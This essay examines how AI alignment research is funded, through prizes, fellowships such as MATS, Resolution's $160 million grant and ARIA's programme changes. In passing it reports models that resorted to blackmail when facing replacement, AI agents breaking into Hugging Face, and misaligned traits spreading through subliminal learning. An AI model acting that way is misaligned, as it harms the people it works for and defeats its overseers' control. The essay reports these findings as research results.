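The Corrigibility Research Fund gives both advance grants and retroactive prizes for research on AI systems that accept correction. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends who gets the money and isn't paid for doing so. His *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) described a plan to give at least $200,000 in 2026, about half through each mechanism. Harms argued that prizes reward work whose quality people can already see, spare researchers an application, and sometimes buy more research per dollar.

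| | Advance grants, first round | Retroactive prizes, to end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $132,000 | $75,000 |
| Recipients | 8 projects | About two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams |
| How Harms found them | Over 100 applications | His own reading and tips from others |
| Who paid if the work failed | The fund | The researcher |
| Typical recipient | Someone new to the field | Someone with finished work |

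The grants mostly went to newcomers. They included $35,000 for a graduate student to build a test of corrigibility and train models to pass it, $12,500 for an engineer in Tokyo to make games about correcting an AI system, and $1,500 for a physician's pilot study. In *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, Harms accepts a good chance that many grantees will produce little of importance, because bringing in outsiders is one of the fund's main aims. It is too early to judge the grants' results.

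Several of these grantees also got early feedback, which a prize can't easily give. Harms turned down their early proposals, and they came back with much better ones after hearing what was wrong. A prize entrant usually learns what the judge thinks only after finishing the work.

The prizes so far can't have caused the work they rewarded. Rubi Hudson received $14,000 for a method that would modify nearly any AI system's goal so that the system gains nothing by resisting correction. The system predicts the reward it would get if it could block a change without penalty, and receives that reward when it accepts the change. Hudson published the method in *Corrigibility Transformation* in October 2025, months before the fund existed, and received the prize at least nine months after publication. The paper was also accepted at ICML, a large AI conference, in 2026.

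Retroactive prizes can affect research only if people expect more prizes to follow. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) hopes to make them regular, predictable and large, but concedes that this round was more ad hoc than he would like and reflected only his own view. The fund first announced prizes for research done in 2026, then also rewarded older work. He aimed to give out more than $60,000 in December. The $75,000 in prizes averaged roughly $6,000 a team, so even a guaranteed average prize wouldn't cover the $20,000 a researcher might need to live on during a four-month project.

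At this size, prizes work better as a supplement to grants, which is how Harms intends them. A grant would get a project started, and a prize would reward it if it went well. Hudson has received both, since the fund also gave his new research group $20,000. A prize with no applications saves researchers time but depends on the judge noticing their work, and Harms admits that he missed Hudson's paper when it came out.

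Applications took much more of Harms's time. *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* describes how he read every one, judged about three quarters unpromising and then asked an AI model for a second opinion. Many looked AI-written, which made him suspicious, but he worried that this suspicion would count against talented outsiders. Almost nobody proposed philosophical work or a mathematical definition of corrigibility. He thinks both are valuable, and one of the eight grants does support a mathematical project. A prize large enough for theorists to plan around might attract more of this work, because they often need only time.

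When a prize has a single judge, researchers may also avoid conclusions they expect him to dislike. Harms has tried to counter this. He wrote in a comment under *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* that he had already set aside some prize money for a critic of corrigibility.

He also wants investors to fund researchers in return for a share of any later prize. Suppose a researcher needs $10,000 and has a 40% chance of winning $30,000. An investor who paid her costs in exchange for the whole prize would receive $12,000 on average, a 20% return, and could spread the risk by backing several people. The researcher would be paid in advance, as with a grant. But the investor, like a grantmaker, would have to guess which researchers were likely to succeed before they had produced anything. Few investors would bother while prizes are this small.

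### Evidence from older prizes

The best historical evidence on contests comes from farm machinery. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. For part of that period, the society rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule, so the economists could compare inventions of each kind in years when a prize was due with those in other years. The fixed schedule matters because the society might otherwise have offered prizes for technologies that were already improving quickly, which could make a simple comparison misleading.

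Prizes greatly increased the number of entries and also seem to have raised the quality of patents. The economists found that inventors hadn't simply moved their effort from other subjects, and that medals mattered more than cash. A medal probably helped a manufacturer sell machines, so winning could be worth much more than the prize itself. Alignment researchers usually have nothing to sell, although a win may help them get a job or a grant. The judges could also test a plough in a field, which makes these competitions more like ARC's estimation challenge than its ELK contest.

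*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) examined prizes for past work. It followed more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines and compared topics whose researchers had won a prize with matched topics that had no prize. In the five to ten years after a prize, the winning topics produced 40% more papers than the matched ones, attracted 37% more new researchers and kept 55% more of the scientists already working on them. Differences in research funding didn't explain the growth.

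Prize committees may just be good at spotting topics that are about to grow, and matching on past papers and citations can't rule this out, just as it couldn't for the HHMI selectors. More papers also don't necessarily mean more progress. But topics grew more when the prize included money and was for recent research, which gives some support to Harms's decision to choose people with newer work over the field's most famous thinkers. His prizes are much less well known than most of those in the study, so they will probably have a smaller effect.

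An alignment funder could copy the agricultural society's rotation by publishing a list of equally important topics, drawing their order at random, and offering a prize for a different one every six months. It could then compare the amount of good work on each topic before, during and after its turn. With only a few topics, the comparison would be rough. Researchers might also hold back finished work until their topic came up, so the funder would need to record when each project began as well as when its results were published.

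## Fellowships in AI safety

Prizes mostly reward people who can already do the research, while fellowships also pay people to learn how. In *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, Larkin (2026) calls mentored research programmes the most common route into a research role for people from outside the field. The largest is MATS, a nonprofit programme based in Berkeley and London, which had 631 alumni by late 2026. Some AI companies also run fellowships.

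### Getting into MATS

For summer 2026, MATS offered places to about 120 of about 2,200 applicants, or one in 18. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 878 completed applications three cohorts earlier. Pivotal Research, which runs a smaller fellowship, typically accepts about 3% of applicants.

According to an unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026), an AI model screened out summer applicants who clearly fell short and graded the rest on research, technical and soft skills. Roughly the top 600 then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS also lets applicants rank the mentors and uses both rankings to match them. Many mentors interview or test applicants first.

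According to MATS, the first form takes a few hours, and applicants who reach the coding assessment for empirical research need another 3 to 5. Mentors' questions and tests take more time. If 2,200 people spend two hours each and the 600 who reach the mentors spend another ten, applicants spend 10,400 hours, or about 87 hours per offer. That is about a sixth of the estimate for OpenAI's 2023 call for proposals.

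MATS has found it hard to predict who will do well. In three cohorts, scores on CodeSignal, the commercial coding test it uses, predicted admission fairly well. An admitted applicant had a higher score than a rejected one 70 to 78% of the time. But among those admitted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. In the cohorts analysed, everything on the application together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings. MATS has no ratings for the people it rejected, so the test may still be useful for excluding weak programmers. Studies of grant reviewers' scores have the same limitation.

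### What fellows get

The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has now had more than 200 fellows. OpenAI opened its Safety Fellowship in 2026. The terms in the table come from the programmes' announcements, except Anthropic's stipend, which comes from the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

| | MATS, winter 2027 | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
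|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 4 months | Nearly 5 months |
| Living costs | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | $3,850 a week | Monthly stipend |
| Computing | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work | About $15,000 a month | Credits for OpenAI's models and other support |
| Project | Worked out with a mentor | Chosen from mentors' ideas | Within OpenAI's priority areas, with a mentor |
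| Expected output | Two milestones, in the past a research plan and a poster | Public output, such as a paper | A paper, benchmark or dataset |

A MATS fellow can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and MATS accepts more than 80% of those who apply. Earlier in the year, MATS (2026) reported that about 75% of all fellows continue and that the extension accounts for about 60% of the time people spend in the programme. Those two figures are consistent, because if three quarters of fellows stay for another 26 weeks, the average fellow spends 12 weeks in the main programme and 19.5 in the extension. Most fellows therefore stay for closer to nine months than three.

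### The wait before a fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced its fellowship on 6 April, closed applications on 3 May, and promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. The programme started on 14 September and ends on 5 February 2027. A fellow therefore waits 134 days between the deadline and the start, up to 83 of them for a decision, and then has 144 days for research. If she began her application on the day of the announcement and finishes her paper on the last day, the process will have taken 305 days, less than half of them spent on research.

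| Programme | Deadline to start (days) | Start to finish (days) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 134 | 144 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 113 | 67 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 135 | 81 |
| Anthropic's fellowship in conceptual reasoning | 76 | 116 |

The wait at MATS is longer than the main programme, but shorter than the programme with a six-month extension. The last row is a separate Anthropic fellowship for philosophers, economists, lawyers and similar experts. According to *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, Anthropic planned to make offers within 23 days of the deadline. This suggests that OpenAI's 83 days were avoidable, although OpenAI may have had many more applications to read.

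Waiting for a fellowship does less harm to the research than waiting for a project grant. A grant proposal becomes more dated while reviewers consider it, but a fellow who chooses her project after arriving can respond to the newest models. Fellowship applicants can also keep their jobs until they have an offer, and they know the dates in advance, whereas applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund often did not know how long they would wait.

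Missing a deadline can delay an applicant longer than the selection process does. Someone who missed the MATS deadline of 6 September 2026 would have to wait until 17 December to apply again, for a cohort that starts on 1 June 2027, almost nine months after the missed deadline. MATS began running three cohorts a year in 2026, which should shorten such gaps.

### Research that fits into a few months

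A fellow who spends three of her 12 weeks choosing a question and two preparing her poster has seven left for research. She needs a project that she can start quickly with a model she has access to, and that is likely to give a clear result. A mathematical idea is a bad choice if she might need a year to find out that it doesn't work.

MATS's extension process could add to this pressure, because it relies on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones from the first 12 weeks. Manso's model predicts that a researcher judged this early will choose safer work. But since most fellows who apply get the extension, the pressure is probably mild.

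A mentor can save a newcomer months by steering her away from a dead end. The mentor also decides much of what she works on, so popular mentors' questions get more attention. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, describes fellowship projects as bets. These projects can show which research areas the field is training new people in.

The company programmes mostly support empirical research. Anthropic's fellows work on "empirical research questions" within the company's priorities, and OpenAI said it was especially interested in empirically grounded work. MATS is broader, with seven tracks that cover subjects including theory, governance and biosecurity. Its empirical track is the only one with its own standardised tests before applicants choose mentors, so it probably attracts the most people.

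### Papers that began in fellowships

Short experiments have produced some well-known results. In one project that Anthropic lists, fellows had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained another model on those sequences. The second model developed the same preference, even though the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, and filtering the data didn't stop it. The fellows called this effect subliminal learning, and it appeared only when the two models were built from the same base model.

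Other Anthropic fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between goals, some models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail. Fellows also published a tool, which researchers elsewhere can use, for tracing the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. Anthropic also credits past fellows with work on Petri, a tool for auditing models.

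An archived MATS homepage features Nina Panickssery's paper on steering the Llama 2 model by changing its internal activity. The paper won an award in 2024 at ACL, a large conference on language technology. The homepage also features the sparse autoencoder paper by Hoagy Cunningham and others, whose work the Long-Term Future Fund also supported. A combined total of the two programmes' successes would be misleading if it counted that paper twice.

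MATS and Anthropic also both list a project on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Anthropic says in its summary that AI agents identified $4.6 million in vulnerabilities. MATS explains in its fuller description that this figure comes from contracts that real attackers had already exploited. When the fellows tested two models on 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws, the models found two flaws, worth $3,694. The newer contracts are the better test of whether an AI agent can make money from unknown flaws, and it cost $3,476 to make the $3,694 with GPT-5.

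### How many fellows publish

More than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. Anthropic reported over 80% for one earlier cohort. The overall figure is lower, perhaps partly because recent fellows haven't had time to finish. MATS alumni have produced more than 215 publications.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives the share of fellows in each cohort who later published at least once. It separates fellows who seem to have stopped after the main programme from those who seem to have taken the extension.

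| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| All four | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) |

The extra months probably explain part of the 16-point gap, since a researcher with a promising result at week 12 needs time to check it and write it up. But MATS chose whom to extend based on how their projects were going, so many of these fellows might have published more even without the extra time. The fellows who left may also have taken jobs where they couldn't publish.

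### Where fellows go afterwards

MATS says that 75% of the people who finished its program before 2026 now work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded active AI safety startups. In January, it put the share working in AI safety or security at about 80%. A 2024 alumni survey by MATS found that 49% had alignment jobs and 29% were doing alignment research independently.

In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Of the 123 people who replied, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Satisfied alumni were probably more likely to reply. Better skills add to the research a person can do, but a stronger résumé may only help them get a job that an equally good researcher would otherwise have taken.

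MATS could learn more about its effect by following the people it nearly accepted. In summer 2026, it put about 63 applicants on a waiting list after mentors had ranked them. Some may have got places later, but those who didn't would make a fairer comparison group than the other 2,000 unsuccessful applicants. If most of that group are working in AI safety two years later, MATS will have made less difference than its 75% figure suggests. Comparing people just above and below the cut-off for reaching mentors would be less useful, because mentors almost never chose anyone near the bottom of the 600 who reached them.

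*The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) makes this kind of comparison in biomedicine. It compares people who scored just high enough to get an NIH postdoctoral fellowship between 1980 and 2000 with applicants who narrowly missed one. A fellowship led to about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of about 20%. Their companion study found that a standard NIH research grant, worth roughly $1.7 million, also led to about one extra paper, but this was an increase of only 7%.

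The contrast fits the idea that money makes more difference to people early in their careers, although the two groups differed in many other ways. A rejected postdoc could often find another laboratory to pay her, so the 20% measures the advantage of a fellowship over the next best option. Someone MATS rejects may have no other way to do alignment research full-time, so the effect could be larger. But she may also get into another fellowship a few months later.

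### Support that lasts for years

A doctoral student has far longer to pursue a question than an Anthropic fellow does. NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship pays a stipend of $37,000 a year for three years, plus $16,000 a year to the university. Anthropic's four-month fellowship costs about $65,000 in stipend and $60,000 in computing per fellow. That total of $125,000 would cover more than two years of an NSF fellowship, though with no comparable computing budget.

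A doctoral student can spend a year on an idea that fails and still finish a thesis. She can also learn mathematics that she would not have time for in a 12-week project. But she depends on one supervisor for much longer than a fellow depends on a mentor. Like other long-term funding, doctoral funding suits alignment theory better than tests of particular models. OpenAI's earlier graduate fellowship lasted one year, which was too short to offer most of these advantages.

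MATS now offers a residency for experienced researchers, which lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. In announcing it, MATS says foundational problems often need "years of sustained, concentrated effort". One track offers a two-year research post as an alternative to a PhD or postdoc. Larkin lists salaries of $155,000 to $285,000.

MATS says it designed the Residency so that people can take risks without fear of unconventional results. Each resident will also get four to eight weeks of support in finding what to do next. Howard Hughes investigators get similar but longer support, lasting two years, when the institute doesn't renew them. The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

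### Independent researchers or company staff

Fellowships could weaken independent alignment research if they mainly prepare people for jobs at AI companies. Anthropic says that over 35% of its past fellows later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety, which would be around 70 people if the figure covers all 200 fellows. Its researchers propose the projects and work closely with each fellow for four months, so the company can also assess potential hires more thoroughly than in a typical job interview.

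Some of these programmes now extend well beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine-learning systems. The conceptual reasoning fellowship pays experts $100,000 to $167,000 for four months of work that includes building tests and training tasks to improve Claude's reasoning in their field. Anthropic has also opened a residency, at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, for professors and other senior people who want to move into AI research full-time. Professors who leave their universities to do so no longer train students there.

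Nonprofit programmes also supply researchers to AI companies. Many MATS mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. MATS describes one track of its Residency as suitable for, among others, alumni "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", which suggests that many alumni want to work at one. Not all alumni stay in safety work. In the 2024 survey, three alumni told MATS they worked on AI capabilities. Two of them were involved in pretraining at Anthropic, one alongside alignment work.

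Supporters of fellowships can answer that most Anthropic fellows did not join the company, and that the company helped many of them find safety work elsewhere. The fellows' papers and tools are public. MATS alumni have started more than 30 organisations and other initiatives, including Apollo Research. Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the programme let the founders see each other's work before they committed to anything. Joseph Bloom, who lived on small donations in 2023, was also a MATS fellow and now leads a team at UK AISI.

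People who join a company may still do useful alignment research, and with better access to its models than outsiders have. OpenAI's fellows, for example, get no access to the company's internal systems. The Next Web noted that OpenAI publicised the fellowship programme hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams. Temporary outsiders can't replace a permanent team with access to unreleased models.

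Much of the disagreement is about what fellowships are for. A fellow who joins a company's alignment team counts as a success if the aim is more alignment research, but not if the aim is to have more people who can check a company's claims and criticise it freely. The hiring figures support the critics on company fellowships, which clearly serve as recruiting channels, though they also produce public research. The case against MATS is weaker, given the organisations its alumni have founded. But its 75% figure combines independent researchers with company staff, so it doesn't show which group has grown more. MATS could help settle this by publishing how many alumni work for each company and on which kind of team.

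Where fellows go next also depends on who is hiring when their funding ends. Someone finishing an extension at $7,680 a month can look for another short grant or take a company salary several times higher. To compete, an independent organisation has to be able to promise a job that will last at least two or three years.

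## Multi-year institutional funding and the $160 million grant to Resolution

Resolution, an alignment nonprofit that launched in June 2026, can afford to offer jobs of that length. In July it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). The grant is slightly larger than the $157 million that Coefficient Giving spread across more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025.

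### How Resolution began

Resolution's founders came from UK AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, who leads the research, was UK AISI's chief scientist and had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Daniel Murfet had left a tenured post in mathematics to join Timaeus. In its launch post, Resolution, then called Sequent, said it hoped to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and employ 40 to 80 people within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

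Resolution says its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. When the Long-Term Future Fund was at its busiest, half its applicants waited more than four weeks for grants that averaged $37,000. Coefficient Giving committed $108 million to Resolution as a base and made the other $52 million conditional on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for regranting to outside researchers. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, though it won't match the equity that AI companies give their staff.

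The announcement doesn't state how many years the money should last. If each employee costs $500,000 a year including overheads, 80 people would cost $40 million a year and 40 people $20 million. The base would then cover staff for 2.7 to 5.4 years, and spending on computing would shorten that.

The conditions on the other $52 million concern growth, and Resolution mentions no test of its research results. This suits exploratory work if Manso is right that people explore more when they won't lose their funding for failing early. But Resolution could apparently qualify for the full sum by hiring quickly, even if its research went badly.

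### The case for one large organisation

Irving and his colleagues think AI companies rely too heavily on experiments with current models, which may not show how a much smarter system would behave. They want reasons to expect good behaviour before anyone trains such a system. One such reason would be a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training and data. Mathematicians have such proofs for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to produce one for neural networks either. It hopes to prove similar results under simplifying assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

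When Irving spoke to Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in June 2026, he gave an example of how theory and experiment can help each other. In a proposed training method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. While Irving was at OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested the idea with people arguing about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several ways to cheat, then got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could make a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither side could locate, so the honest debater couldn't refute it. Irving says the problem is easy to describe in a mathematical model, where researchers can look for a version of debate that avoids it. They don't yet have a good solution.

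This supports Resolution's plan to combine the two kinds of work. It is weaker support for doing so on a large scale, since it took only a few people at OpenAI to find the problem.

Resolution argues for a large organisation partly because its researchers can talk to each other more often. If superintelligence is three years away, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will do so about six times before then, while people in one building can do so every week. For instance, Timaeus's theory might show when during training a developer should intervene to shape a model's behaviour, but it can't determine which behaviour to aim for. The UK AISI researchers might help with that through their work on scalable oversight, which develops methods for supervising systems that are more capable than people. However, the two groups discovered how well their work fitted together while they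 were still separate organisations, so such exchanges don't require a merger.

A large organisation can also spend more on automating its research. Resolution wants AI models to do much of the mathematics and run many of the experiments, with people choosing what is worth pursuing. AI systems may produce results faster than people can spot the wrong ones, but checking results against both theory and experiment should help. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 apparent findings, of which 100 are true. An experimental check that passes 95% of true findings and 10% of false ones would leave 95 true and 90 false. If an equally accurate theoretical check made unrelated mistakes, applying it to those findings would leave about 90 true and 9 false.

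The second check helps much less if both checks make the same mistakes, which could happen if researchers start from a bad definition. Resolution accepts that errors of judgement like this are very hard to catch, and says it isn't confident that automation will work in time.

The remaining argument is that one large organisation may find it easier to get access to the strongest models. AI companies may share these only with outsiders who have very good security, and governments may also have a say. Eight small groups would each have to pay for their own security, while one large organisation can spread the cost across all its research.

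Resolution has a federated structure to keep some of the advantages of small groups. A handful of research directors report to Irving but have substantial freedom over their teams' research, culture and hiring. This should protect approaches that Irving doubts. It also weakens the argument from frequent exchange, because directors who choose their own direction may have little reason to work on each other's problems.

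### A new team with its own doubts

Resolution's Agent Foundations team is an example of the research this freedom allows. Its first members, Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, will continue a line of theory associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They study what minds and goals are, including how an AI system forms concepts and when one agent can trust another. Few recent calls for proposals suited such questions, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI.

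The Agent Foundations team disagrees with parts of Resolution's plan. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says he thinks most AI safety work, including his own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. He joined partly to see whether AI can speed up his research and isn't sure how much it will. He also worried that work on automating alignment research might help companies build more capable systems, though he expects Resolution to avoid that. He doesn't want the team's joining to be taken as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does.

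Resolution hired people who say this openly, which is a good sign for its independence of thought. There is little else to judge it by, since its announcements so far are about plans, people and money, and a six-month-old organisation could hardly have finished the research it proposes. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he eventually hopes to show AI companies proofs or small experiments in which one training method fails and another succeeds, and to advise them to try the second at full scale. Outsiders could check such results, which would be a fairer measure of the grant than the number of staff.

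### Faster and larger grants at Coefficient Giving

Resolution got its money during a rapid expansion at Coefficient Giving. The figures below cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding.

| Period | Committed ($m) |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 168 |
| 2025 | 351 |
| August 2026 alone | 352 |
| 2026, expected total | over 1,000 |

Commitments grow faster than research spending when grants get longer. A two-year grant of $70 million may add $70 million to one year's commitments, but it lets the recipient spend only about $35 million a year.

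Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and removed steps, especially for applications clearly above its standard. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. Coefficient Giving says this puts decisions closer to the people who know most about each grant. It also encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more, including higher salaries and larger computing budgets. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

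| Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions | Not stated |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | 2 years |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 years |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | Initial grant |

Redwood studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Epoch AI measures AI progress. Its new three-year grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years, so its yearly support will be at least 2.7 times as high. This fits Epoch's plan to roughly triple its capacity.

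Redwood's recent work shows one advantage of funding an organisation instead of a project. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group. Nobody could have applied in advance for a grant to investigate the incident, and a call for proposals afterwards would have taken months. Redwood already employed suitable people. Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started and was still funding it (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

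Tsimerman got his answer 12 days after first speaking to Coefficient Giving. He has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and wants to encourage other leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Irving had led research teams at two AI companies and in government. The funder could learn a great deal about both applicants before speaking to them, and it had years of experience with Redwood and Epoch.

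An unknown researcher can't expect the same speed, because her application is rarely "clearly above the bar" at first sight and she gains less from a shortcut for applications that are. Under the targets in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, an applicant could expect to wait about 14 weeks for an answer, more than twice as long as Resolution waited, for a grant that would probably be under $1 million. The quicker procedures may have shortened the wait since then, but Coefficient Giving's examples all involve people it knew or could easily check.

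Coefficient Giving has opened another route with *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects. Newcomers can apply, although Coefficient Giving thinks many of the best potential founders work at leading AI companies. It could fairly test whether its decisions have become faster for newcomers by publishing decision times separately for new applicants and existing grantees, including rejected applications.

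### How ARIA changed course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, gives its programme directors control over a multi-year plan without putting the researchers in one organisation. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to show that AI could manage systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees of safety. He hoped this would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check for those guarantees.

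The programme has since changed more than once.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | Current plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing and checking proofs | Proofs about AI that controls physical systems | Wider scope and more money |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one team to develop AI that uses the tools | Cancelled |
| Applications | Mostly physical systems, such as energy and supply chains | Mainly cybersecurity |

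The cancelled part was the most similar to Resolution's grant. In April 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited proposals for a "Machine Learning Organisation". According to DevelopmentAid's June listing, *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), the second phase offered the £18 million to a single founding team. ARIA had stopped the competition by late November.

Dalrymple describes the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. Close to the application deadline, he told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised he could, but he quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive when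 they called him.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned towards cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the direction also changed because an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. One current aim, proving that security-critical software is free of certain flaws, is useful but further from alignment than the original plan.

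If Dalrymple's forecast was right, ARIA avoided spending nearly a third of its budget on something AI companies were about to provide. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task estimated to take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The test supports the forecast about programming in general, but it doesn't show that ordinary models would have matched a team that spent £18 million on the specialised skills Dalrymple wanted.

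Researchers who already had contracts did fairly well. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, existing application projects would run to their planned end, and a few might get extensions. The contracts for tools didn't change. Funding for theory also remained stable, and ARIA's *Funded projects* list shows many of the mathematical projects still active in 2026. But anyone preparing for the cancelled rounds lost that work. One team on an early application project had interviewed more than 80 people about medicine supply chains, and could no longer compete for the second round.

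ARIA's director can redirect money more easily than Irving because she doesn't employ the researchers. If Resolution's plan for automation fails, its leaders will have to decide whether to end or change the jobs of people they hired. But a Resolution researcher who finds a better idea can start on it the next day, whereas an ARIA team has to finish its contract or persuade the director. Whoever holds the money for several years needs the authority to change the plan. Both arrangements provide it, to the funder's director at ARIA and to the research organization's own leaders at Resolution.

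### Dependence on one funder

Resolution starts with Coefficient Giving as its sole funder and hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it can show results. This plan would leave it vulnerable to a shortfall when it had the most people to pay. A funding gap would affect dozens of researchers at once, more than any small nonprofit could hire.

Coefficient Giving has more than one donor. Cari Tuna, who founded it with her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, told Stanford PACS (2026) that it directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. It reported giving just over $1 billion across all its causes that year, so about a fifth came from outside the couple. This makes the money somewhat safer, but the same staff still choose the grants, so the extra donors don't help a group the staff reject.

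The new donors' wealth may also be tied to AI. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' valuations. If the valuations fell, money for groups like Redwood could shrink even though the technology was just as dangerous.

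Critics also worry about influence. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Resolution stayed outside the companies partly for this reason. Its founders wrote that they "might need to yell" if they found only obstacles to alignment, and that this is easier from outside. Irving told 80,000 Hours in June that the right time to slow AI development is now, though he thinks it would be hard for one company to do so alone. Resolution had not yet announced the grant, so the interview doesn't show whether the money has made him more cautious about what he says. A better test would be whether Resolution stands by a conclusion its funder dislikes, which would be easier if it had a second large funder.

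### Two people to approve a grant

A grant can go ahead on the judgement of one investigator and one approver. Coefficient Giving hasn't said whether grants as large as Resolution's need more than two people. Research on grant review suggests that averaging independent scores from more reviewers improves decisions, up to about four reviewers. An investigator and an approver probably provide less of a check than two independent reviewers, because the approver usually starts from the investigator's recommendation.

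Coefficient Giving can reply that, without the old steps, each grantmaker now handles more grants and good applicants spend less time waiting. Extra approvers who know little about a subject may add delay without adding much knowledge. This argument is stronger for a $200,000 grant than for a $160 million one. Even ten outside experts at $20,000 each would have added just over 0.1% to the cost of Resolution's grant, and they could have reported within the same six weeks.

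Coefficient Giving could also ask outside researchers to review Resolution's work after two years and publish their findings, without making the remaining salaries depend on the review. The studies of Howard Hughes investigators suggest that eminent scientists do well with long, flexible support, but those scientists also faced a review at the end of each term.

### Where the experienced researchers come from

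Resolution concedes that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may make the shortage worse for others. If it reaches 60 staff and 40 of them would otherwise have done alignment research elsewhere, the field gains 20 people. If working together also makes the 40 a quarter more productive, the gain is equivalent to 30 people. The gain would be larger if their old employers hired replacements, and smaller if those employers lost their best leaders and declined.

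Among the founders' former employers, Timaeus has already lost its research head and other staff, and UK AISI has lost people who ran the Alignment Project, one of the few large open competitions in the field. One of them, Alex Holness-Tofts, had led the project's strategy and operations. Resolution plans to offset some of the harm by publishing quickly, sharing its automation tools where security allows, and encouraging donors to support smaller groups. Its regranting budget could also help, though researchers elsewhere might then depend on a competitor for money.

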